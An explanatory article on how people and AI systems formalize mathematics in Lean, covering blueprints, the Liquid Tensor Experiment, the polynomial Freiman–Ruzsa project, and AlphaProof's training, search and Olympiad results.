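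The factor also doesn't measure how long each line takes to write. Multiplying out (x + y)(x + 2y)(x + 3y) took about 30 lines in early proof assistants, because the author had to apply the rules of algebra one at a time. The tactic `ring` now does this in one line. Mathematicians write "without loss of generality" when one case stands for all the others, and both Flyspeck and the odd-order project had a tactic to supply some of the reasoning behind that phrase.

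Even when the library already contained the right lemma, the person writing the proof had to find it, because HOL Light users nearly always have to cite a theorem by its exact name. Hales, who kept a record of about ten thousand searches, reports that searching took up much of the time spent writing proofs.

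## What does a human-written blueprint contribute?

Hales planned the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in a printed book. Many large Lean projects now keep their plan, or blueprint, on a website built with software by the mathematician Patrick Massot. *Lean blueprints*, the software's documentation, traces it to a 2020 project that formalized how to turn a sphere inside out.

A blueprint is ordinary mathematics written in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use for papers, with a few added commands. `\lean` names the matching definition or theorem in Lean, `\uses` lists what an entry depends on, and `\leanok` marks a statement or a proof as done in Lean. The software uses these commands to draw a graph with a node for each entry and arrows for the dependencies. Blue means work can start, green means it is done, and orange means the entry needs more writing first.

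### A blueprint with five lemmas

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes makes a small example. Here n! stands for 1 × 2 × … × n.

| Lemma | Statement | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every whole number n ≥ 1 has a prime factor. | none |
| 2 | If 1 ≤ k ≤ n, then k divides n!. | none |
| 3 | If k ≥ 1 divides both a and a + 1, then k = 1. | none |
| 4 | No prime p ≤ n divides n! + 1. | 2, 3 |
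| 5 | For every n there is a prime larger than n. | 1, 4 |

The blueprint entry for Lemma 4 could look like this:

```
\begin{lemma}
  \label{lem:four}
  \lean{no_small_prime_factor}
  \leanok
  No prime $p \le n$ divides $n! + 1$.
\end{lemma}
\begin{proof}
  \uses{lem:two, lem:three}
  By Lemma 2, $p$ divides $n!$. If $p$ also divided $n! + 1$,
  then $p = 1$ by Lemma 3, but 1 is not prime.
\end{proof}
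```

The statement has a `\leanok` and the proof does not, so someone has written the statement in Lean but nobody has finished the proof.

Three people can start on Lemmas 1, 2 and 3 right away. Lemmas 4 and 5 depend on earlier lemmas, but work on them need not wait for those lemmas to be proved. Once Lemmas 2 and 3 are stated in Lean, with `sorry` in place of their proofs, a fourth person can use them to prove Lemma 4. In *CFP* (Han, 2023), a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum about the software, Yaël Dillies notes that nodes fairly often turn green before their prerequisites do. A missing definition is a more serious obstacle, because nobody can state the lemma without it.

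Lemma 1 is false for n = 1, which has no prime factor. Whoever tries to prove it will get stuck there and change "n ≥ 1" to "n ≥ 2". Lean then rechecks the project. Lemmas 2, 3 and 4 are unaffected. If someone has already proved Lemma 5, that proof now fails where it applies Lemma 1 to n! + 1, and needs one more line showing that n! + 1 is at least 2. On paper, the author would have to remember every place that used Lemma 1. Massot (2021), in *Why formalize mathematics?*, argues that for research, this ability to change a statement without losing track of what is proved matters more than certainty about each step.

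The blueprint also contains human judgements that the software does not check. Massot has authors list dependencies by hand because mathematicians constantly use definitions without citing them, so collecting the cross-references in a text would miss many dependencies. In the same discussion, Terence Tao points out that `\leanok` on a statement means someone is satisfied with it, not merely that it compiles.

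### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a mathematician in Bonn, asked the Lean community to check a theorem. He and Dustin Clausen were developing condensed sets as a replacement for topological spaces, and needed the theorem to make their theory work for analysis over the real numbers. The theorem states that certain Ext groups are all zero. Roughly, Ext groups measure the ways of combining two objects into a larger one.

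Scholze's *Liquid tensor experiment* (2020) explains why the proof needed checking. Scholze had spent much of 2019 obsessed with it and thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed. Scholze also admitted that his wrong arguments had sometimes been very persuasive, including twice in selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

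Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, led the project. In *liquid tensor experiment*, Commelin (2021) reported in January that he, Adam Topaz and Kevin Buzzard had written the target statement in Lean, and described two strands of work that people could pursue independently. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), Commelin posted separate pieces of the proof on the forum, and volunteers took those that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student, spent a week on one of them, Gordan's lemma. Scholze answered questions throughout.

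Dividing the work required the team to spell out what each object had to do. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, give the Ext groups as an example. The team could introduce them with `sorry` in place of a definition, then list the properties that the rest of the proof needed, with `sorry` in place of their proofs. Others could use those properties immediately. Later the team had to redefine the Ext groups so that they also applied to sequences of objects. Proofs that used only the listed properties did not depend on the old definition, and Lean flagged any proofs that did. But Commelin (2022), in *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, recalls that some large proofs and libraries still needed painful rewriting.

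The listing of properties also led to new mathematics. To compute Ext groups, Scholze's proof used Breen–Deligne resolutions, which replace a group with a sequence of more manageable ones. The proof that these resolutions exist relies on results from homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. Commelin recounts that the team wrote down the properties of the resolutions and then discovered an easier object that behaved similarly. Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a progress report, names two crucial properties:

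- The construction has to respect maps between groups.
- Applied to two copies of a group A side by side, it has to give the same result as two copies of the construction for A, up to a suitable kind of equivalence.

MacLane's existing Q′ construction has both properties, and the team could formalize it directly. Using it required one more lemma: if the groups Extⁱ(Q′(A), B) are zero for all i ≥ 0, then the groups Extⁱ(A, B) are also zero for all i ≥ 0. The team knew of no source for this lemma in the literature.

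This is the best evidence that planning a formalization can produce new mathematics. A referee checking the original proof would have had no reason to look for a replacement for the homotopy theory, because citing it was acceptable. The team looked for one because it would have had to formalize everything it cited.

The project reached its first milestone on May 29, 2021, when Lean accepted the part of the proof that Scholze was least sure of. The full theorem followed 19 months after the request, on July 14, 2022, according to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022).

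After the first milestone, Scholze called Lean an assistant in "navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is", in a passage that Commelin and Topaz quote. His main difficulty in finding the proof had been keeping all its objects in mind at once. Scholze also wrote that he had not understood why the argument worked until the team had to formalize the convex geometry behind Gordan's lemma. He then saw that the key step turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about integers.

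### The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem

In November 2023 Tao, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners proved a well-known conjecture in combinatorics about sets of n-bit strings, which are added bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0. Informally, a set that hardly grows when added to itself is close to being a subspace. For a set A of such strings, A + A is the set of all sums of two members. *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, the website of the formalization project, gives the precise statement: if A + A has at most K times as many members as A, then A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subspace no larger than A.

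On November 13, four days after the paper came out, Tao (2023) proposed in *Welcome!* to formalize the proof. Lean accepted the complete proof 22 days later, on December 5. About thirty people took part, according to Plus' *Proof assistants part 2*.

Tao spent most of his time organizing the blueprint and coordinating people. In *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, Tao (2023) estimates that he wrote about 5% of the code. Many contributors worked on one small task without understanding the whole proof, and some did not even work in a neighbouring field. Rémy Degenne contributed more than 5,000 lines of code, and thought that none concerned the main part of the paper. They were all about entropy, a measure of uncertainty whose basic properties the paper recalls in an appendix.

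This only works if the blueprint is detailed enough. In the same discussion, Floris van Doorn, one of the people writing the Lean code, was impressed that an outsider could formalize a single lemma without knowing its context, and remarked that such detail is not easy to write. Tao compared the blueprint to a programming language that people, not computers, compile. Contributors found only minor typos in the paper, but they found more mistakes in the blueprint, including missing hypotheses and wrong dependencies, all easy to fix.

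Tao took the experience as a sign that mathematicians could lead such projects without much skill in Lean. Commelin cautioned that Tao had received so much help because the project was famous. The proof was also relatively easy to plan. Tao (2023) wrote during the project that the paper was short and elementary enough for one person to write most of the blueprint in advance, but that a larger project would need a group.

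Unlike the Liquid Tensor Experiment's blueprint, this one mainly made the work faster. Jyun-Jie Liao later improved the result, lowering the exponent from 12 to 11 by changing a constant in the proof from 1/9 to 1/8. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, thinks the existing Lean code made the improvement fairly easy to formalize. But Liao's idea appeared in a comment on Tao's blog, so it is not clear that the formalization helped him find it.

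### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Buzzard observed during the Freiman–Ruzsa discussion that a new paper in combinatorics can be fairly close to the axioms, whereas one in algebraic number theory may depend on thousands of pages of earlier work. Whoever writes a blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem therefore has to decide how much of that earlier work to include.

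The British research funder EPSRC gave Buzzard £1 million over five years. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that Buzzard promised only to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s. In Lean, this means stating those results and leaving `sorry` in place of their proofs. Dillies remarked in 2023 that Buzzard would never get a green node for Fermat in the blueprint within the five years if a node could turn green only when nothing it depended on contained a `sorry`.

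Buzzard also had to choose which proof to formalize, and he picked a modern one based on ideas of Chandrashekhar Khare, Richard Taylor and others instead of the original argument from the 1990s. The choice still matters now that Anthropic's system has formalized the theorem, because that system followed a 1995 account of the original argument. Buzzard's remaining aims are to add basic objects of modern number theory to mathlib and to create a document in which people can explore the modern proof. He thinks the document is perhaps the most important part of the project, and doubts that Anthropic will create one.

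### People plan, Gauss writes the Lean

The prime number theorem states that there are about x / ln x primes up to a large number x. A stronger version gives a more precise estimate and limits its error. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. announced that its AI agent Gauss had formalized the stronger version. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, answered questions from the Lean community about who had done what:

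- *The blueprint.* People wrote it, although a language model supplied some of the informal proofs.
- *The Lean code.* Gauss wrote four of the files. Three others came from an existing human-led project, with a few statements changed and the proofs repaired by Gauss.
- *Getting unstuck.* When Gauss failed to prove a lemma, it produced an analysis of the failure. The step could be too big, the Lean statement could be wrong, or the blueprint itself could contain a mistake. People then corrected the text or added intermediate lemmas.
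- *Checking statements.* People read the critical Lean statements and adjusted the blueprint when Gauss had misformalized something.

Topaz thought that most of the lemmas in this blueprint would be unwritten steps in an ordinary proof. The division of labour therefore differed from that in the Freiman–Ruzsa project, where the blueprint had to be detailed enough for a Lean expert. People kept adding detail to this blueprint until there was enough for Gauss.

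Math Inc. compared the roughly three weeks this took with about 18 months for the earlier project. Jason Rute thought the comparison needed context, because the people in the earlier project were not Lean experts and were partly there to learn, and other formal proofs of the prime number theorem had probably taken less time. Gauss could also build on the earlier project's results. Rute counted only about 30 definitions in the new code, all basic. He doubted the approach could handle Fermat's Last Theorem, partly because someone at Math Inc. would have to learn the proof first, but an AI system formalized the theorem less than a year later.

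### AI takes over the planning

In early 2026 AI could already draft a blueprint, but people still had to repair it. In *LeanArchitect*, Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026) had AI draft one for a version of Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables. GPT-5 Pro wrote an informal proof and split it into Lean lemmas, each with a `sorry` in place of its proof. A second AI system, Aristotle, tried to prove the lemmas. After GPT-5 Pro revised the plan, Aristotle proved all but three.

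The remaining failures all arose because the plan used Lean's ordinary derivative, instead of one that ignores points outside a given interval, for functions that were differentiable only on an interval. This made some of the lemmas false. A person corrected the statements and proved what was left. Asking GPT-5 Pro to refine the plan had not reliably helped, partly because Aristotle reported little more than which lemmas it had failed to prove.

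LeanArchitect also reads dependencies directly from the Lean code, which helps people find mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues converted existing blueprints, they found a theorem that nothing used and a missing arrow. In another project, Tao noticed that an AI-written proof of a lemma used none of the surrounding lemmas. The lemma's formal statement compiled but was wrong.

By the summer, AI systems were doing most kinds of planning:

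- *Splitting a proof into lemmas.* *LEAP* (2026) describes an agent that drafts its own blueprint and breaks goals into smaller ones as it goes along.
- *Finding missing definitions.* In *Beyond the Library* (2026), one agent lists the concepts a paper needs that mathlib lacks. Others formalize them in order of dependency, and another judges whether the results are faithful to the paper.
- *Maintaining the plan.* *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) assigns one agent to divide up the work and another to write the blueprint and keep it in step with the Lean code.

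In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues used about 30,000 agents to formalize a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages within a week. *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalized all seven target theorems from two new research papers, with no `sorry` placeholders, by splitting each paper into a graph of lemmas and revising the graph during the work. A commercial agent used for comparison failed. This suggests that a good plan helps AI agents for much the same reason it helped Tao's volunteers. It divides one long task into many short ones, so a failure in one need not ruin the rest.

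There is less evidence that AI has taken over the kind of planning that changed the proof in the Liquid Tensor Experiment. AI systems that formalize mathematics start from a textbook or research paper that already supplies the strategy and many of the lemmas. According to Buzzard, even the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem faithfully follows the early literature and adds nothing to the mathematics. But these systems set out to formalize existing arguments, so their results do not show whether they could have found a substitute for Breen–Deligne resolutions if they had needed one.

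## What did people supply to AlphaProof?

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, is given only a statement in Lean and has to find the proof itself, unlike the systems that formalize textbooks and papers. Its training is modelled on that of the company's AlphaZero program, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, but AlphaProof is rewarded when Lean accepts a proof instead of when it wins a game. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in enough detail to separate what people supplied from what the system produced.

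AlphaProof is no longer the state of the art. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a Gemini model scored 35 of 42 points at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

### A network that reads Lean

AlphaProof's central component is a language model with 3 billion parameters, called the proof network. It reads the current assumptions and what remains to be proved, as a person would see them in the Lean editor. It then suggests a few tactics to try and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. A chess program similarly needs candidate moves and a judgement of the position.

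The team first trained the network to predict text, using about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public code and mathematics. It removed all Lean code from this material, partly to keep out formal proofs of the problems it would later use as tests.

AlphaProof learned Lean from the human proofs in mathlib. Each step of a proof gives a pair: the situation before the step and the tactic the author chose. The team extracted about 300,000 such pairs, containing some 5 million tokens of tactics, or 1/60,000 of the amount of text used in the first stage. From these the network learned to write tactics. It also learned to make a first estimate of difficulty, because the human proofs show how many steps were left at each point. This training took about 10 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

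### From one million problems to eighty million

AlphaProof needed statements to prove during training, and people had written far too few in Lean. The team collected about a million problems in ordinary language and built an autoformalizer to translate their statements, but not solutions, into Lean.

The autoformalizer also began with human work. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, ranging from pre-algebra to Olympiad level, and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated those 50 examples to supply reasoning for the other translations, which produced about 7,000 training examples. The team trained a version of Gemini on them and had it translate problems that already had a correct Lean version. A low-powered AlphaProof then tried to prove that the new statement and the correct one were equivalent. The team added successful translations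 to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

A bad translation could pass this test if a strong prover proved both statements separately, because Lean's axiom `propext` makes all true statements equal to one another. Limiting the prover's computation presumably helped, because a weak prover can do this only when both statements are easy to prove.

The autoformalizer turned the million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, because it translated each problem in several ways and the team reran it whenever it improved. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than AlphaProof's main training.

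Before the 2024 Olympiad, a panel of about three Lean experts judged the translation model's versions of 50 earlier Olympiad problems and 50 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. With one attempt per problem, the model correctly translated 60% of the Olympiad problems and 64% of the Putnam problems. Its accuracy on the Olympiad problems was 81% in algebra and 77% in number theory, but only 33% in combinatorics. If it was similarly accurate on the training problems, tens of millions of the 80 million statements did not match the original problems.

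Translation errors matter little for training, because the prover is given only the translated statement and not the original wording. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n³ ≥ n for every positive integer n, and the translation loses the word "positive". The new statement is false, since n = −2 would give −8 ≥ −2, but it is still a good exercise. Lean can check a disproof just as it checks a proof, and looking for a counterexample is useful practice.

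A mistake in translation can also make a statement trivial, but then AlphaProof soon proves it and moves on. Translating each problem several times raises the chance that at least one version is right. Mistakes are serious only when somebody wants an answer to the original question, as at the Olympiad.

### Searching for a proof

The network's first suggestion is often wrong, so AlphaProof explores many possibilities in a tree. Each node is a situation in Lean, and each branch is a tactic that leads to another situation. The search repeats three steps, and one repetition is called a simulation:

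1. Start at the original goal and follow promising tactics to a situation the search has not yet explored.
2. Ask the network for six tactics and an estimate of the remaining difficulty. Lean runs the tactics, and the search discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same situation.
3. Pass the estimate back up the path, so that later simulations can use it.

At a situation s, the search chooses the tactic a with the highest value of

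Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1).

Q is higher when the proof seems nearly finished. If k steps seem left, Q is 0.99 to the power k − 1, which is 1 for one step, about 0.90 for 11 steps and 0.37 for 101. The rest of the formula favours tactics the search has rarely tried. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried tactic a at s, N(s) is the total for all tactics there, and c(s) sets the balance between the two parts of the formula. π(a|s) is the probability the network assigned to the tactic.

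The setting τ flattens those probabilities. Hubert and colleagues give its value as 200 in the supplement, which turns probabilities of 50% and 1% into weights of 0.997 and 0.977. The network's probabilities for the six tactics therefore have little effect on the search. The network guides the search mainly by choosing those six tactics and estimating difficulty.

Proofs differ from games when a goal splits. To prove "P and Q", one must prove both P and Q. AlphaProof treats these as separate subgoals and works first on the one that looks harder. This makes sense because if one subgoal can't be proved, work on the other is wasted.

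The scoring subtracts one point per tactic, but when a proof splits into subgoals, it counts only the longest branch. Two subgoals that need 5 and 6 tactics score −6, while two that need 1 and 10 score −10, although both pairs total 11 tactics. Training therefore rewards AlphaProof for dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt because it can return to any earlier situation, unlike a board game player, who has to commit to a move before the opponent replies. It can also generate more tactics at a situation it visits often. With the published settings, it generates a second batch after about 2,150 visits.

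A completed proof goes through ordinary Lean once more, and a separate command confirms that it uses only the three standard axioms.

### Learning from its own proofs

In the main training phase, AlphaProof worked through the 80 million statements, along with about 3,500 that people had written in Lean. For each attempt, a program called the matchmaker picked a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove it.

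The matchmaker prioritized statements that AlphaProof had tried fewer than eight times or solved only some of the time. Statements it kept failing to solve came up less often, statements it could reliably prove almost never came up, and statements it had disproved never came up again. A new statement got 250 simulations, and each recent failure raised that number by 17%, up to 16,000. This gave AlphaProof a steady supply of problems near the limit of its ability without anyone having to grade their difficulty.

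The network learned only from attempts that succeeded. From each proof or disproof, it learned which tactic worked in each situation and how many steps remained. As it improved, it solved harder statements, which gave it new material to learn from.

AlphaProof continued to train on human proofs throughout this phase, with 10% of the training examples coming from mathlib and 90% from its own proofs. It could store up to 60 million pairs from its own proofs, compared with 300,000 from mathlib. With that store full, the network would therefore train on any given human example about 22 times as often as on one of its own.

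The phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with much more search.

### A training course for a single problem

When a long search fails, AlphaProof can train on the problem itself, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem in Lean, such as simpler cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems, using 791 curated examples of how to turn a problem into a variant. Another program makes small, systematic changes to the assumptions and the goal. The most promising variants are then used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of variants for a single problem.

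A copy of AlphaProof then tries to prove or disprove the variants and the original, and learns from its successes as in the main training. If the original is about all real numbers, for instance, practising on the same claim for integers may help. False variants do no harm here either. Training on the original stops once AlphaProof proves it.

Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past Olympiad problems and 189 from the Putnam, all of which people had translated into Lean:

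| Method and computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row is expensive. At 500 TPU-days each, the 258 Olympiad problems would take 129,000 TPU-days, more than the whole main training phase.

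### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. The team stopped AlphaProof's main training before the 2024 problems came out, so it could not have practised on them. The results were:

| Problem | Subject | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Find all real α for which ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is always a multiple of n | Solved by AlphaProof |
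| 2 | Number theory | Find all positive integers a, b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is eventually constant | Solved by AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Prove a pattern in a sequence where each new term counts how often the previous one has appeared | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | Prove that two angles add up to 180° | Solved by AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Find how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid with hidden monsters | Unsolved |
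| 6 | Algebra | Find how many values f(r) + f(−r) can take for a certain kind of function f | Solved by AlphaProof |

(⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to an integer.)

Four perfect solutions earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) notes that 58 of the 609 contestants won gold and only five solved Problem 6. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each, while AlphaProof needed two to three days of test-time training for each problem it solved. Buzzard remarked at the time that the students would have solved far more problems if they had been given three days.

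People translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean. The judges had told the team that they cared whether the system could solve the formal problems, not whether it could translate them. In a side experiment, the autoformalizer correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved. AlphaProof might therefore have earned the same score without the hand translation, although someone would still have had to check the automatic translations.

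Problem 5 was hard to translate even for the experts, who had no working version after a day. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an essay that goes through the problems one by one, explains that the difficulty lay in the snail's "strategy". The idea is easy for a person, but in Lean one has to define an attempt, what the snail knows after each attempt, and a rule that turns this knowledge into the next attempt.

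Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, which was also AlphaProof's weakest subject on past Olympiads. Even with 500 TPU-days per problem, it solved 20% of the past combinatorics problems, compared with 73% in algebra and 76% in number theory. The autoformalizer was also weakest in combinatorics. Bad translations may have left AlphaProof with too little good practice in the subject. Or combinatorics may be poorly suited to Lean, which would make both translating and proving harder. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

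Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6 ask for an answer as well as a proof. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, confirmed that the Lean statement of Problem 1 was essentially this:

```
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i in Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = _ := by
  sorry
```

The curly brackets describe the set of all α with the required property, ∣ means "divides", and the underscore is where the answer goes. One could fill the blank with the left-hand side itself, which would make the theorem trivially true, so a person still has to decide what counts as an answer.

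Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs and had some hand-written examples to follow, proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. For Problem 1, a wrong candidate is usually easy to eliminate. For example, "all integers" fails for α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3 is not a multiple of 2. The correct answer is the even integers.

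AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. The answer to Problem 6 is 2, and refuting a larger number requires proving that a smaller limit holds for every function of the given kind, which is a large part of the problem. Gemini's list also included the right answer for Problem 5, so AlphaProof lacked only the proof there.

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions and gave each full points. Gowers was impressed that the program found a non-obvious construction. *AlphaProof and the IMO* is more critical of the proof of Problem 6, which works through a long list of cases and doesn't seem to establish anything general about the function. The essay describes the solution to Problem 2 as closer to a human one, since it uses the key idea of looking at remainders after division by ab + 1.

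People wrote the explanatory comments in the published proofs. AlphaProof's Lean code was strange. Floris van Doorn noticed that the proof of Problem 2 begins with an induction on the number 12, in which the base case contains the whole argument and the induction step is trivial.

Geometry needed a separate system because mathlib lacked much of what Olympiad geometry uses, including incircles, and the team could not state many of the problems in Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 has its own language for geometry and solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving it in that language. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that the system could solve 84% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024.

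### Who contributed what

| | Supplied by people | Generated by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics | |
| Library | Lean, mathlib, about 100 extra theorems and some new tactics | |
| Proof steps | 300,000 from mathlib | A store of up to 60 million from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs |
| Problems | About 1 million in ordinary language and 3,500 in Lean | About 80 million statements in Lean |
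| Examples for the autoformalizer | 2,500 translations, about 50 with reasoning | Most of the final 70,000 examples |
| Variants | 791 curated examples | Hundreds of thousands for each hard problem |
| 2024 Olympiad | Lean statements, example answers, marking | 500 candidate answers per problem and three proofs |
| Design | Network, search, scoring and training schedule | |

Some of the human contributions are tiny compared with what was produced from them. There were 32,000 machine-made statements for every problem the experts translated by hand. But the size of an input is a poor guide to how much it mattered. Measuring that would require training AlphaProof again without the input, and the published comparisons mostly vary the amount of computing instead. Hubert and colleagues did find that the quality and number of the variants affect how well test-time training works. The curve for the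 main training phase begins with a network that has already learned from mathlib, so it shows how much AlphaProof gained by practising, but not whether it could have started without human proofs. Later provers give better evidence on that question.

Geometry offers the best available evidence of mathlib's value. Where mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state a geometry problem, AlphaProof could not work on it, however much computing power it had. The announcement thanks the people who built Lean and mathlib and says AlphaProof would have been impossible without them.

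### How close is this to AlphaZero?

AlphaZero needed only the rules of a game. AlphaProof had rules too, because Lean's rules determine which steps are valid and when a proof is finished. Like AlphaZero, it learned from its own successes. Its odd proofs suggest that it went well beyond copying people. Kim Morrison, a mathematician who works on Lean, took their bizarre syntax as a sign that AlphaProof was closer to AlphaZero playing against Lean than to Gemini reading human proofs.

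There was some doubt about how much AlphaZero's search contributed. In the discussion with Wieser, one participant quoted Stanislas Polu, who had worked on earlier AI provers and had never been convinced that this kind of search beat expert iteration. Expert iteration is a simpler loop in which a model attempts many statements and trains on the proofs that pass. The later paper shows that more search helps AlphaProof, but not whether expert iteration with the same amount of computing would have done as well.

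A chess program can start learning by playing random legal moves, because some of those games will end with a winner. Random text is almost never a valid Lean tactic, let alone a proof, so AlphaProof had to start from what it had learned from people's code, mathematics and proofs.

AlphaZero also did not need a collection of problems. Every game of chess starts from the same position, and playing leads to all the others. As the player improves, so does its opponent, which keeps the games challenging. Lean has no such starting position, and the matchmaker could adjust the difficulty only by choosing from statements that already existed.

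*AlphaProof and the IMO* says that a system preparing for a competition needs to practise on problems roughly like those it will face. AlphaProof's million source problems gave it that practice, because people had already chosen them as worth solving. A program could in principle generate random statements from Lean's grammar instead, but the paper says that most of them would probably be trivial.

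## Do theorem provers still need human proofs to learn from?

AlphaProof relied on four kinds of human data: formal proofs to imitate, problems to practise on, ordinary text and code to learn language and mathematics from, and a library of definitions and lemmas to cite. Later systems generate most of their own formal proofs and many of their own statements. Only very small systems have managed without human text or a human-built library.

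Human formal proofs have always been scarce. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) mentions a collection of about 500 megabytes from the libraries of five proof assistants, while GitHub holds terabytes of Python code. Human proofs are also imperfect teaching material. As *Nazrin* (2026) points out, people polish a finished proof until it is short and easy to check, which hides how they found it. For example, the line `use s + t` in the proof about even numbers doesn't show how anyone thought of it.

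### How expert iteration works

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-f used a language model to propose the steps of formal proofs. Its training combined text from the web with proofs written by people. Two years later Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, had a Lean version of GPT-f learn from its own proofs as well. The method, expert iteration, has four steps:

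1. Train a language model on web text and then on human proofs from mathlib.
2. Have the model attempt every statement in a collection, and let Lean check the attempts.
3. Add the proofs that pass to the training data and remove duplicates.
4. Retrain the model on the enlarged data, which still includes the human proofs, and go back to step 2.

Nobody has to know a proof of the statements in step 2. Suppose there are 10,000 of them and the model makes eight attempts at each. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

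| Difficulty | Statements | Success rate per attempt | Chance of a proof in eight attempts | Expected proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 | 30% | 94% | 1,885 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 2% | 15% | 448 |
| Hard | 5,000 | 0.001% | 0.008% | 0.4 |

The first round yields about 2,333 proofs. Suppose retraining on them raises the success rate per attempt on the remaining 2,552 medium statements from 2% to 10%. A second round of eight attempts at each statement then proves about 1,453 of them. Without retraining, the same number of attempts would prove about 381.

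The loop can stall when statements are too hard. In each round, the model makes 40,000 attempts at the hard statements and can expect to find less than one proof. If the collection contained only hard statements, the model would have almost nothing to learn from, and the next round would go no better. A graded collection avoids this because practice on the medium statements can also make the model better at the hard ones. If its success rate on the hard statements rose to 0.1%, the same 40,000 attempts would produce about 40 proofs.

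### A ladder of inequalities

Polu and colleagues tested this idea with a program that builds inequalities by combining well-known ones. It produced 800 statements at each of seven difficulty levels. The model also got 100 easy inequalities with proofs, to introduce it to the subject. With expert iteration, it eventually proved six statements at the hardest level. When the researchers skipped the retraining and let the model keep trying, it proved none. Six out of 800 is a low yield, but both runs used the same statements, so the retraining must have made the difference.

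The loop helped even where human proofs already existed. On about 25,000 theorems from mathlib, the share the model could prove rose from 68% in the first round to 76% in the ninth, and the average proof shrank from 4.8 steps to 4.0. By then the model had generated more than 90% of its training data. On mathlib theorems excluded from training, its success rate with one attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%.

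The gain was smaller on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems whose test set has 244 statements. The researchers wrote 327 textbook exercises in Lean by hand, without proofs, for the model to practice on. It eventually solved 100 of them. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 33.6% of the miniF2F test set before expert iteration, 35.2% after practice on mathlib alone and 36.6% after practice on everything. The researchers suspected that their exercises left too many gaps in difficulty. Writing a statement takes much less work than writing a full proof, but these 327 statements helped only a little.

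### Millions of translated problems

The next step was to let machines write the statements too. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) describes a system that took competition problems people had written in ordinary language, translated them into Lean, filtered out poor translations and searched for proofs of the rest. The resulting training set had 8 million formal statements with proofs. After training on it, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 46.3% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts each, and 52% over all its attempts. GPT-4 solved 23.0% with 64 attempts. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new data, because the two systems started from different models.

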